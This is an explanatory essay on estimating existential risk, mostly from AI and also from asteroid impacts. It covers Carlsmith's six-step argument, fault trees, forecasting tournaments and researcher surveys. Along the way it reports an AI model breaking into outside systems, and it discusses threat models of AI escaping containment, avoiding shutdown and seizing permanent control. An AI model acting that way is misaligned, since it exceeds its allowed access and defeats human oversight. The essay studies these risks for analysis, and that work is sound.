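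The evidence on the third step is weaker and more mixed. Anthropic's tests before release missed the recklessness that Claude Mythos 5 later showed when it broke into outside systems. A misaligned system could look attractive to deploy in roughly the same way, but one company's failure doesn't establish that a safe system would have been much harder to build. For the fourth step, the incidents of 2026 are the kind of small accidents Carlsmith expected, and this step depends on how well developers and governments respond to them. There is almost no direct evidence on the fifth step, because no AI system has come near causing a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power.

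The next table shows the product when the first two steps are certain and the estimates for the other steps change.

| Inputs | Probability of catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Carlsmith's original figures | 5.1% |
| Steps 1 and 2 at 100% | 9.9% |
| Steps 1 and 2 at 100%, step 3 at 80% | 20% |
| Steps 1 and 2 at 100%, steps 3 and 5 at 80% | 40% |
| Steps 1 and 2 at 100%, step 5 at 10% | 2.5% |

Progress in AI capabilities can therefore at most double Carlsmith's estimate through the first two steps. Across the last four rows alone, the choice of figures for alignment and for humanity's ability to recover changes the result by a factor of 16.

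Lowering the probability of a step can change the answer by a larger factor than raising it. Raising a 40% step to certainty multiplies the answer by 2.5, and raising a 95% step to certainty hardly changes it. But lowering any step far enough can push the answer as close to zero as you like, however high the other probabilities are.

### Fault trees

Carlsmith's chain describes one route to disaster, but there may be several. Engineers who assess nuclear power plants have the same problem because a reactor can fail in many ways. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the two kinds of diagram they use. An event tree starts with something going wrong and branches according to whether each safety system succeeds or fails. A fault tree starts with the final disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could have caused it. Carlsmith's six steps are, in effect,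 one path through an event tree.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a machine that improves itself until it can take over the world. Near the top are six conditions, all of which must hold:

- Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
- People build a "seed AI" that can start the process.
- Containment fails.
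- Human attempts to give the machine safe goals fail.
- The machine does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

An AND gate joins these conditions. It passes a failure upwards only if everything beneath it has happened, so the probabilities multiply, as they do in a chain. An OR gate passes a failure upwards if anything beneath it has happened. For two independent events with probabilities *p* and *q*, the two gates give

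$$P(\text{AND}) = pq \qquad P(\text{OR}) = 1 - (1-p)(1-q)$$

The creation of a seed AI sits above an OR gate because any one of several routes would be enough. People might design one from scratch, copy a whole human brain into software, or find some other way. The brain-copying branch has its own AND gate, because it requires scanning a brain, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model. If each of the three main branches had an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be $1 - 0.8^3$, or about 49%. An estimator whose chain included only one of them would put 20% for that step and get a final answer less than half as large.

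A tree is useful only if its gates are correct, and nobody knows which kind some of them should be. For example, developers might try to make a machine's goals safe before it starts improving itself, and might also correct it along the way. If either measure is enough by itself, a disaster requires both to fail, so the tree needs an AND gate. If safety requires both measures, one failure is enough to cause a disaster, so the tree needs an OR gate. If each measure has an independent 30% chance of failure, the AND gate gives a 9% chance of disaster and the OR gate gives 51%. Barrett and Baum mark such places "AND/OR?" and suggest assigning a probability to each version. In this example, treating the two versions as equally likely gives 30%.

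AND and OR gates are easy to confuse. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if the limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the measures to contain the finished superintelligence fail. In the next sentence, they say that the machine gains its advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. If each failure independently had a 50% chance, the combined probability would be 75% under the first description and 25% under the second.

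The tree contains no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum thought that estimating them properly would take a lot more research. They meant the tree partly as a guide to action. For example, a board that reviews risky projects might be good at stopping a large brain-copying project but bad at stopping an AI that emerges from networks already in use, and the tree has a separate place for each effect. But without probabilities, a government can't use the tree to decide which measures are worth paying for. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* makes a similar criticism of analyses of catastrophic AI risk more generally, saying that they are difficult to use for setting priorities or risk thresholds.

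A probability calculated from this tree would also measure something different from Carlsmith's. Barrett and Baum assume that losing control to a superintelligence is not in itself a catastrophe, whereas Carlsmith is 95% sure that permanent, unintended loss of power would be. Their tree also omits AI takeovers that don't involve self-improvement. Its top six conditions must all hold, so assigning 50% to each would give 1.6%, however many routes the lower branches contained.

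### Whether long chains push the answer too low

Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, agrees with Carlsmith that the risk is at least 5% but thinks this estimate is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he partly attributes the low estimate to what he calls the multi-stage fallacy. People tend to avoid very high probabilities, so each extra step lowers the product even if it adds no real obstacle. Someone who assigns 50% to every step gets 12.5% from three steps and 1.6% from six.

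Correlation between the steps causes a subtler error. Imagine a forecaster who thinks that either the pessimists or the optimists understand AI, with equal probability. If the pessimists are right, each of six steps has a 90% chance. If the optimists are right, each has a 30% chance. Each step therefore has a 60% chance on average, and multiplying the six averages gives $0.6^6$, or about 5%. But the forecaster's true probability of catastrophe is the average of $0.9^6$ and $0.3^6$, which is about 27%.

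The chain would also give 27% if the forecaster properly conditioned each step on the earlier ones. Each step that comes true is evidence that the pessimists are right, so the six probabilities should be roughly 60%, 75%, 84%, 88%, 89% and 90%. This is hard to do in one's head. Soares argues more generally that if events follow the first couple of steps somebody named in advance, that person probably understood something important, and we should be less uncertain about the rest.

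Carlsmith's report already lists most of these dangers. He replies that a short argument can hide necessary steps, and that some outcomes are conjunctions, such as being struck by lightning while winning the lottery. He also doubts that the steps are as closely linked as Soares thinks. For instance, the difficulty of alignment seems to have little to do with how soon people build powerful AI. He accepts that the figures could still be linked through a common question, such as whether Yudkowsky is right about AI in general, which is the kind of link in the example above.

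He allowed for some correlation between the steps, saying that his figure for the fourth "goes up a lot" if the second and third are true. He also tried the argument with three steps, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a fairly weak test, as he more or less admits, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six steps.

The omission of other routes seems to me the wrong thing to argue about, because both sides agree on it.

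Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound for this reason, and Soares also expects some catastrophes that don't fit the steps. The estimate is a lower bound only if the figures for the six steps are right.

Soares prefers to compare this chain with a second one, in which humanity survives only if several things go well. Three such conditions at 50% each would imply an 87.5% chance of disaster. Carlsmith answers that survival probably doesn't require all of them, since even a mediocre research community might solve an easy version of the alignment problem. The estimate can therefore depend mostly on whether disaster or survival is treated as the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

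The strongest reason to write out the steps is that doing so shows where people disagree. For the three-step version, Soares gives 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. Replacing Carlsmith's first figure, which covers when powerful AI will arrive, with Soares's raises Carlsmith's estimate only from 4.6% to 6%. Nearly all of the gap comes from their different views on how hard alignment is and what happens after somebody deploys a misaligned system. Soares doubts that there will be trillion-dollar accidents that stop short of catastrophe, because he expects AI to pass through that range of ability too quickly.

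*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) used the steps similarly. It turned Carlsmith's premises into related claims and separated out some preconditions, such as whether a system knows that it is in training.

Open Philanthropy also asked outside reviewers for their own estimates, which Carlsmith collected in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The philosopher Christian Tarsney estimated 3.5%, close to Carlsmith's total, but he thought alignment was more likely to be a problem than Carlsmith did and high-impact failures were less likely to follow. Thorstad, the critic of the intelligence explosion, estimated 0.00002%, more than three million times lower than Soares's figure.

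Two of Thorstad's answers account for most of this. He gave 0.1% to the third step and 0.5% to the fifth. If both were replaced with Carlsmith's 40%, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%. One reader found his original number laughable. Another pointed out that extreme probabilities are fine in principle, but suggested more hesitation about very low figures in a chain than about very high ones. That is sensible advice, because a single low figure can greatly reduce the total, but it isn't a reason to think Thorstad is wrong.

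### Distributions in place of single numbers

Carlsmith gave each step a single probability, though he was unsure about all of them. Alex Bates argues in *Dissolving AI Risk* that this uncertainty changes the result. He wrote the essay for a competition run by the philanthropic Future Fund, which itself estimated a 15% chance of catastrophe if people built AGI.

Bates asked readers of three websites where people discuss AI risk to estimate the probability of each step in an argument adapted from Carlsmith's. Forty-two replied, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. He borrowed a method that Sandberg, Ord and Eric Drexler had used to study why we see no alien civilisations. A computer takes a randomly chosen person's answer to the first step, another's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplies them. Bates repeated this 5,000 times to get a spread of possible risks.

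Multiplying the average answers had given 18.7%. In the simulation, about half of the results were below 3%, and Bates's headline estimate was 1.6%. These figures are lower because of the asymmetry described earlier. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a final answer of 100% can't raise that.

The 1.6% depends on an unusual kind of average, the geometric mean of the odds. It is calculated by converting each probability to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root (where n is the number of probabilities) and converting the result back to a probability. This method gives very low results a lot of influence. Suppose a coin toss decides whether the risk is 1% or 50%. The geometric method gives about 9%, but the chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 25.5%, which is the figure to use for a bet.

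Bates's own results show the problem. In about 5% of his simulations the risk was 50% or more. Those cases alone contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the overall probability, so someone who believed the whole distribution could not also believe that the risk was 1.6%. The ordinary average of the simulations was 9.6%. In fact, when the steps are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages, so replacing single numbers with distributions can't lower the overall probability by itself. (The 18.7% was higher because Bates had used the geometric method to average the answers to each step.)

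The main criticism is that the simulation treats the steps as independent. It mixes different people's answers, so one person's consistently high figures will nearly always be combined with somebody else's low one. Bates concedes that his method is "incredibly brittle" when the steps are correlated. In reply to critics, he also multiplied each respondent's answers without mixing them, which raised the geometric figure from 1.6% to 2.3% and the ordinary average from 9.6% to 17.3%. When he removed outliers by dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the geometric figure rose to about 7%.

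Bates's claim about the typical result is more defensible than his main estimate. A person can put the overall risk at 10% while thinking that the true danger is more likely than not to be small, because a minority of very dangerous possibilities accounts for most of the 10%. It would then be valuable to find out whether one of those possibilities is real. In Bates's simulations, the most useful clue was whether people could stop a misaligned AI from turning its first gains into permanent control. Respondents who described themselves as experts put the chance of failing to stop it at about three in four, and the others put it at about one in two. This was the only large difference between the two groups, and it concerns the same step on which Carlsmith, Soares and Thorstad disagree so widely.

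## Estimating the AI risk by asking researchers and forecasters

Most people who have a figure for AI risk base it on a general sense of how dangerous the technology is, rather than on multiplying six probabilities. Researchers can survey many people for these judgements, which gives individual mistakes some chance to cancel out. It is less obvious whom to ask. AI researchers know the subject, but hardly anybody has tracked the accuracy of their predictions. Superforecasters have good records, though mostly on political and economic questions that resolve within a year or two.

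### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute brought researchers and forecasters together in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The contest ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants.

Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, debated their forecasts, and could revise them. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for another round of debate. Finally, the teams saw one another's forecasts and reasons and could revise once more. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the process, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*.

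The institute wanted to pay participants for accuracy, but nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting that humanity would be extinct by 2100. It promised prizes for accurate answers to questions about 2024 and 2030. For later dates it used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predict what the other superforecasters and experts will answer, and earn more the closer they come. It also gave prizes for good written arguments.

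Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median forecasts for AI. The extinction question also covered any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Human extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
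| | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Eighty-eight superforecasters and about 30 AI experts answered these questions. The experts' estimate for extinction was eight times the superforecasters' for 2100, 37 times for 2050, and 200 times for 2030. In relative terms, the groups disagreed most about the near future. The 6% and 1% quoted earlier for extinction from any cause come from the same tournament.

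Both figures for AI are much lower than Ord's 1 in 10, partly because Ord also counts takeovers that leave survivors. An expert who put extinction at 3% and accepted Greenblatt's guess that about a quarter of takeovers would end in extinction should put takeover at about 12%, slightly above Ord's figure. By the same calculation, a superforecaster who put extinction at 0.38% should put takeover at only 1.5%.

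After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070, meaning cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much as that would. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Anyone who held both of the superforecasters' figures would have to put the chance of AGI by 2070 below 23%, because a higher chance would imply a total extinction risk above 0.225%. A group's medians need not be consistent in this way, and the two questions defined extinction slightly differently. Still, the superforecasters' low estimates in 2022 seem to have come partly from doubting that AGI was near.

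### Why the argument moved so few people

Hardly anyone changed their mind, even among the most active participants, and even though there was money for persuading others.

Some participants blamed the way the organisers ran the tournament. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote an account that Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* quotes at length. Participants tried to persuade each other on 59 questions, and the organisers wanted everyone to concentrate on at least 15. McCluskey would rather have spent the time on a few important ones, such as how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters suspected that recent AI progress was hype, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why it might not be. McCluskey also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, although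 the contest was supposed to include AI experts.

Other participants commented online under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Teams argued in written threads, often among about a dozen people, most of them under anonymous usernames. One person recalled that feedback usually took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten nearly everything that wasn't in their notes. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

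These complaints suggest that a better-run debate would have worked. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest instead that participants mainly looked for support for what they already believed, which is easier when no result will arrive in time to show that they were wrong. If they had treated each new argument as evidence, their views should have drawn closer together over four months. In support of this explanation, Karger and colleagues found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried other people were.

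The first of those findings also has an innocent explanation, since someone who expects the danger to come with superintelligence has no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024. It is harder to excuse misjudging what other people think.

Participants who gave high figures for AI also tended to give high figures for pathogens and nuclear war, which suggests that much of their disagreement existed before they took part. Knowing a lot about machine learning wouldn't make anyone more afraid of nuclear war, so the pattern looks more like a general difference in how fragile people think civilisation is, or in how willing they are to write down very small numbers.

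### What the two camps disagree about

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a much narrower project, which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. They recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, and gave them eight weeks and video calls to discuss a single subject. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were all experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy and others in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members regard AI as one of the most important risks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

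At the start of the debate, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%. Little of this small change was due to the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

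The project defined an existential catastrophe as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. This excludes much of what worries people about AI, such as a permanent takeover in which AI systems ran a booming economy with a billion powerless humans in it. One reader of the project's summary thought extinction was about a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes in general, and found the focus on extinction potentially misleading.

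Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. The organisers therefore looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change people's minds, and focused on those that would be answered by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair's forecasts from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

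Even a good crux usually changes an estimate only slightly. In one example they give, a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25% finds a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower their estimate to 6.2%, but the other answer, which has an 80% chance, would raise it only to 29.7%.

In early 2026, METR found that agents could plausibly start a small rogue operation but could not make it robust against shutdown, which falls short of a yes on the first crux. The concerned participants cared most about evidence of progress in alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to see lethal new technologies or an AI system harmfully seeking power. Sceptics generally gave little weight to theory but said real demonstrations would sway them. The Claude break-ins of 2026 are closer to that kind of evidence than anything available in 2023, so it would be well worth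 asking the same 11 people again.

The two groups disagreed largely about whether the harm would come this century, and much of their disagreement disappears over longer periods. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make human life miserable within the next thousand years. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

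That 405-year difference seems to come from different starting assumptions. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents when humans arrived. The concerned group was also readier to trust arguments with several steps, like Carlsmith's, which the sceptics thought were a poor way to predict anything. The sceptics still took the risk from AI seriously, and one wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

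### Surveys of AI researchers

Both projects relied on a few experts who had chosen to spend weeks discussing catastrophes. In October 2023, AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) collected answers from a much broader group, 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI journals or conferences. In one question, respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The question set no deadline. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

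The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very large figures. Five people who answered 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 53% would produce the same median of 5% and mean of 16.2%. The median is the middle answer, so it would still be 5% if the two highest answers were even higher.

These answers are probably out of date. Between the 2022 and 2023 editions of the survey, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of AI outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. Their opinions have presumably moved further since, because they had seen nothing like the models of 2026.

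The respondents may also not represent the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* says that AI Impacts approached about 20,000 researchers, so roughly one in seven took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them assumed the outlook of people who already believed AI was an existential threat, and that asking in this way promoted the idea. A survey about extinction can hardly avoid mentioning it, but if other researchers declined for the same reason, those who replied were more worried than the field as a whole.

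University College London polled more than 4,200 AI researchers in summer 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reports that 54% thought AI had more benefits than risks, while 9% thought the opposite. In answer to an open question about what one thing worried them most, about 3% gave priority to existential risks. This result is compatible with the 5% median. A researcher can give human extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation because it is already here.

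*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an estimate at the other extreme, from the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard. The organisers used a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question, with a choice of ranges, and the average answer before anyone had spoken was 50.5%. People who attend such an event are obviously not typical, and the wording and the two years of progress between the surveys probably mattered as well. Even so, the tenfold difference in the median is a good reason to describe who gave any such figure when quoting it.

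More recent surveys suggest growing unease but don't necessarily measure the risk. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This is a view about policy, which someone might hold whether they put the risk at 2% or 40%.

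### How much the wording matters

AI Impacts asked its respondents about extinction in several ways. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The wording had a noticeable effect, but it didn't change the overall result.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public alongside the tournament. When it asked for odds, such as 1 in 1,000, instead of percentages, people's estimates of extinction risk were about six orders of magnitude lower. That is the difference between 5% and 1 in 20 million. Someone who could give either answer doesn't have a stable opinion for a survey to measure. A commenter on the institute's announcement suggested that people associate percentages with events like elections, where the answer is usually between 5% and 95%, and odds with lotteries. Another thought that very unlikely examples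 in the question might have influenced people more than the format did.

Nobody had tested whether experts and superforecasters react the same way. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. The first commenter replied that a smaller effect could still matter, since even a thousandfold drop would transform the results. But the tournament's superforecasters gave 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030, so using percentages didn't stop them from giving very low estimates. The objection is more serious for surveys in which busy researchers may answer a long list of questions without having thought about extinction before.

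### Estimates made public in 2026

In February 2026 the organisers of a small meeting for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine allowed the organisers to publish their answers, which ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%.

The question didn't mention AI, so the figures strictly cover all causes, although permanent disempowerment is hard to imagine without AI. The respondents also understood "disempowerment" differently, so two people could expect the same future and report different risks. One didn't count a future in which human preferences kept a major influence, even if humans as they are today no longer existed. Another put extinction below 10% and thought that permanent disempowerment might not be bad.

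Nearly everyone at the meeting had already decided that existential risk deserved their time, and one critic complained that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared outlook and then circulated influential memos among them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. Comparing answers within the group may be more useful. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected dates account for about 6% of the variation in the answers, and most of the disagreement, even among people who work on the problem, is about something other than speed.

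In September several researchers gave much shorter-term estimates under their own names, after an Anthropic researcher publicly warned of human extinction. The table combines the statements in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) with a later one by Nate Soares, which Life.ru's *Шансы пережить эпоху ИИ — меньше 50%?* (2026) takes from Business Insider.

| Person | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
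|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic | Human extinction from AI | Next decade | Over 10% |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | Human extinction | Three years | 70%, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | AI destroys humanity | Next ten years | Over 50% |

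It would be wrong to average these estimates. Williams's figure assumes that nobody intervenes, so it isn't necessarily higher than Soares's, which allows for whatever Soares expects people to do. Irving's has no date, so it can't be converted to an annual risk. Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher, gave no number, but *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that he saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which is a different outcome from extinction.

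The time frame of an estimate is easily lost when the estimate is repeated. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later describes it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". A 10% risk over about four years instead of ten would mean an annual risk of 2.6% rather than 1%. Shendruk mainly objects that such a number makes a wild claim sound scientific, an objection that applies to some degree to every probability based on judgment.

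Selection bias is probably strongest in these public statements. A researcher who thinks the risk is 0.5% has little reason to announce it, and a newspaper has even less reason to print it. The statements show that some people with senior jobs at the leading companies hold very high estimates and are willing to say so in public, but they provide almost no evidence of what a typical colleague thinks. The range of estimates is still very wide. Williams's 70% is 700,000 times the median superforecaster's 2022 estimate for extinction from AI by 2030, although Williams attached a condition and had four more years of evidence.

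### Whether short-term accuracy carries over

Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 yet, but the tournament also asked about nearer dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of its 172 questions. Four concerned progress in AI, and both groups were far too cautious. These are the probabilities they gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
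|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had thought this 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had, so a reader who began undecided between the two groups' views of AI progress should now favour the experts by 3.7 to 1. Multiplying the ratios for all four results would give about 65 to 1, but that greatly overstates the evidence, because the four results mostly reflect one surprise, the rapid improvement of language models.

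The experts did worse on green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the experts had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Both groups also far overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, and the experts missed by more. It looks as though the experts in each subject tended to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to be the field where progress was fast. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

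The typical member of each group did no better than a simple rule predicting that nothing would change. That rule also gives extinction a probability of zero, and it would score well every year until extinction happened. Good short-term scores are therefore weak support for giving an unprecedented event a low probability. When the institute tested for a connection, participants who had done better on the 38 questions gave neither higher nor lower estimates of long-term risk than the others.

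The superforecasters' olympiad miss shows that they underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their own answers indicate that if they had been sure of AGI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 would have been about 1% instead of 0.38%. That is a large correction, but it is still well below the experts' 6% on the same assumption. The rest of the gap is about what very capable AI would do and whether people could stop it, and a gold medal in mathematics isn't evidence about either. The miss casts more doubt on their extinction forecast for 2030, because a forecaster who thinks AGI is decades away will give extinction in the next eight years a tiny probability. They gave only a 1% chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that AGI existed, against the experts' 9%.

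The miss may also indirectly weaken the sceptics' case against extinction. Sceptics in the 2023 project relied on the assumption that the world changes slowly, both when they predicted AI progress and when they dismissed sudden extinction. The assumption failed badly for AI progress, the only one of the two where it could be tested. It may still hold for extinction, which also depends on how many people there are and how physically difficult it is to kill everyone, but it deserves less trust than it got in 2022.

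Superforecasters have since come to expect faster progress in AI capabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from spring 2026, they expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey a few weeks later in which superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and experts gave 62%.

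The experts on that panel still thought much larger disasters were unlikely. Their median probability of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 2% if AI progressed slowly to 2030, and 10% if by then it matched or surpassed the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Even the higher figure was only about the same as the 2022 estimate from the tournament's AI experts. Some forecasters, like Carlsmith, expected smaller disasters to prompt precautions first.

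Other tests of forecasting skill don't clearly favor either the higher or the lower risk estimates. In the tournament, people who were best at predicting everyone else's answers gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters by this measure put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24%. Superforecasters did better than experts on this measure, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small circle who have often discussed forecasts together. They were no better than the experts at predicting experts. On the other side, the research group Epoch AI found that another group's median forecasts of 2025 progress on benchmarks related to AI research were mostly accurate, and three-quarters of that group had given more than a 10% chance that very advanced AI would lead to something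 as bad as extinction. Metaculus, a public forecasting site with a strong record, put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 30% in summer 2022, when the tournament's superforecasters said 9%.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, had put the risk of extinction from AI at 33%, while the tournament's best-informed participants put it at 3% or lower. After Alexander read McCluskey's account of their arguments, deferring to them completely seemed wrong, but ignoring them seemed arrogant, so Alexander lowered the estimate to between 20% and 25%. That was a larger concession, in percentage points, than either side in the tournament had made to the other.

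## Estimating the risk from asteroid impact

The chance that an asteroid will end humanity this century depends on how often asteroids hit the Earth, how many of them astronomers have already checked, and how much damage an impact would do. For asteroids of one size, the risk is

$$P = f \times u \times k$$

where *f* is the long-run probability of an impact per century, *u* is the share of those asteroids that nobody has found yet, and *k* is the probability that such an impact would be an existential catastrophe. The total is the sum over all sizes. (The formula assumes that the asteroids already found will miss, which is a safe assumption for the larger ones over the next hundred years.) Astronomers can measure *f* and *u* fairly well. *k* is mostly a matter of judgement, because no large asteroid has struck since people began keeping records.

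### How often asteroids strike

Oceans, erosion and geological activity hide or destroy most craters on the Earth, so researchers count them on the Moon and scale the result up. They also count near-Earth asteroids through telescopes and work out from the orbits how often one should hit. Salotti (2022), in *Humanity extinction by asteroid impact*, uses a formula for the number of near-Earth asteroids wider than *D* kilometres:

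$$N = 1148 \times D^{-2.354}$$

This predicts five asteroids wider than 10 km, and astronomers know of four. It also predicts that asteroids ten times as wide are about 226 times as rare.

An asteroid at least 1 km wide hits the Earth about once every 500,000 years, and one at least 5 km wide about once every 6 million, according to figures collected in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019). *How cost-effective are efforts to detect near-Earth-objects?* (Newberry, 2021) gives Ord's own inputs, which are a 1 in 5,000 chance per century of an impact by an object 1–10 km wide (also once per 500,000 years) and a 1 in 1.5 million chance for one at least 10 km wide (once per 150 million years). An asteroid roughly 10 km wide wiped out about 75% of species, including most of the dinosaurs, 66 million years ago.

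Impact rates for the largest objects are much less certain. Salotti notes that the Moon's giant impact basins are all more than 3 billion years old, so averaging impacts over the Moon's whole history may overstate the present danger.

### What the surveys have ruled out

In 1998 the US Congress asked NASA to find 90% of near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025) lists 874 and estimates that about 50 remain, so the search is about 95% complete. It is only about 45% complete for asteroids wider than 140 metres, which could destroy a city. Astronomers had found 11,373 of those and expected another 14,000. By November 2026 the European Space Agency's database held 43,112 near-Earth asteroids of all sizes. Of these, 2,215 were on its list of objects with some chance, usually tiny, of hitting the Earth.

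Finding an asteroid is useful because astronomers can then predict its orbit. It can hit the Earth only if the two orbits almost exactly cross and both bodies reach the crossing at the same time. Monitoring systems compute many slightly different orbits that fit the observations and check whether any ends in an impact. *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years* (Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues, 2023) reports that none of the known kilometre-sized asteroids threatens the Earth in the next 100 years.

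Beyond a century or two, small errors build up until an asteroid could be almost anywhere along its orbit. The shape of the orbit stays predictable for longer, so Fuentes-Muñoz and colleagues could work out which asteroids' orbits will pass within about four lunar distances of the Earth's. They found about 40 such asteroids at present and nearly 150 over the next thousand years. Scientific American's *Will Humans Ever Go Extinct?* cites a 2022 ESA analysis that gives 1950 DA, an asteroid 1.3 km wide, a 1 in 50,000 chance of hitting the Earth in March 2880.

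If surveys have found 95% of kilometre-sized asteroids and none of those will hit this century, all the remaining danger comes from the other 5%. Assuming these are no more likely to hit than the rest seemed before the surveys, the estimated risk falls from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 100,000. Ord's figure is 1 in 120,000. For asteroids of 10 km or more, he lowers his estimate a hundredfold, to 1 in 150 million, because astronomers have very probably found them all and none they have found is on course to hit Earth.

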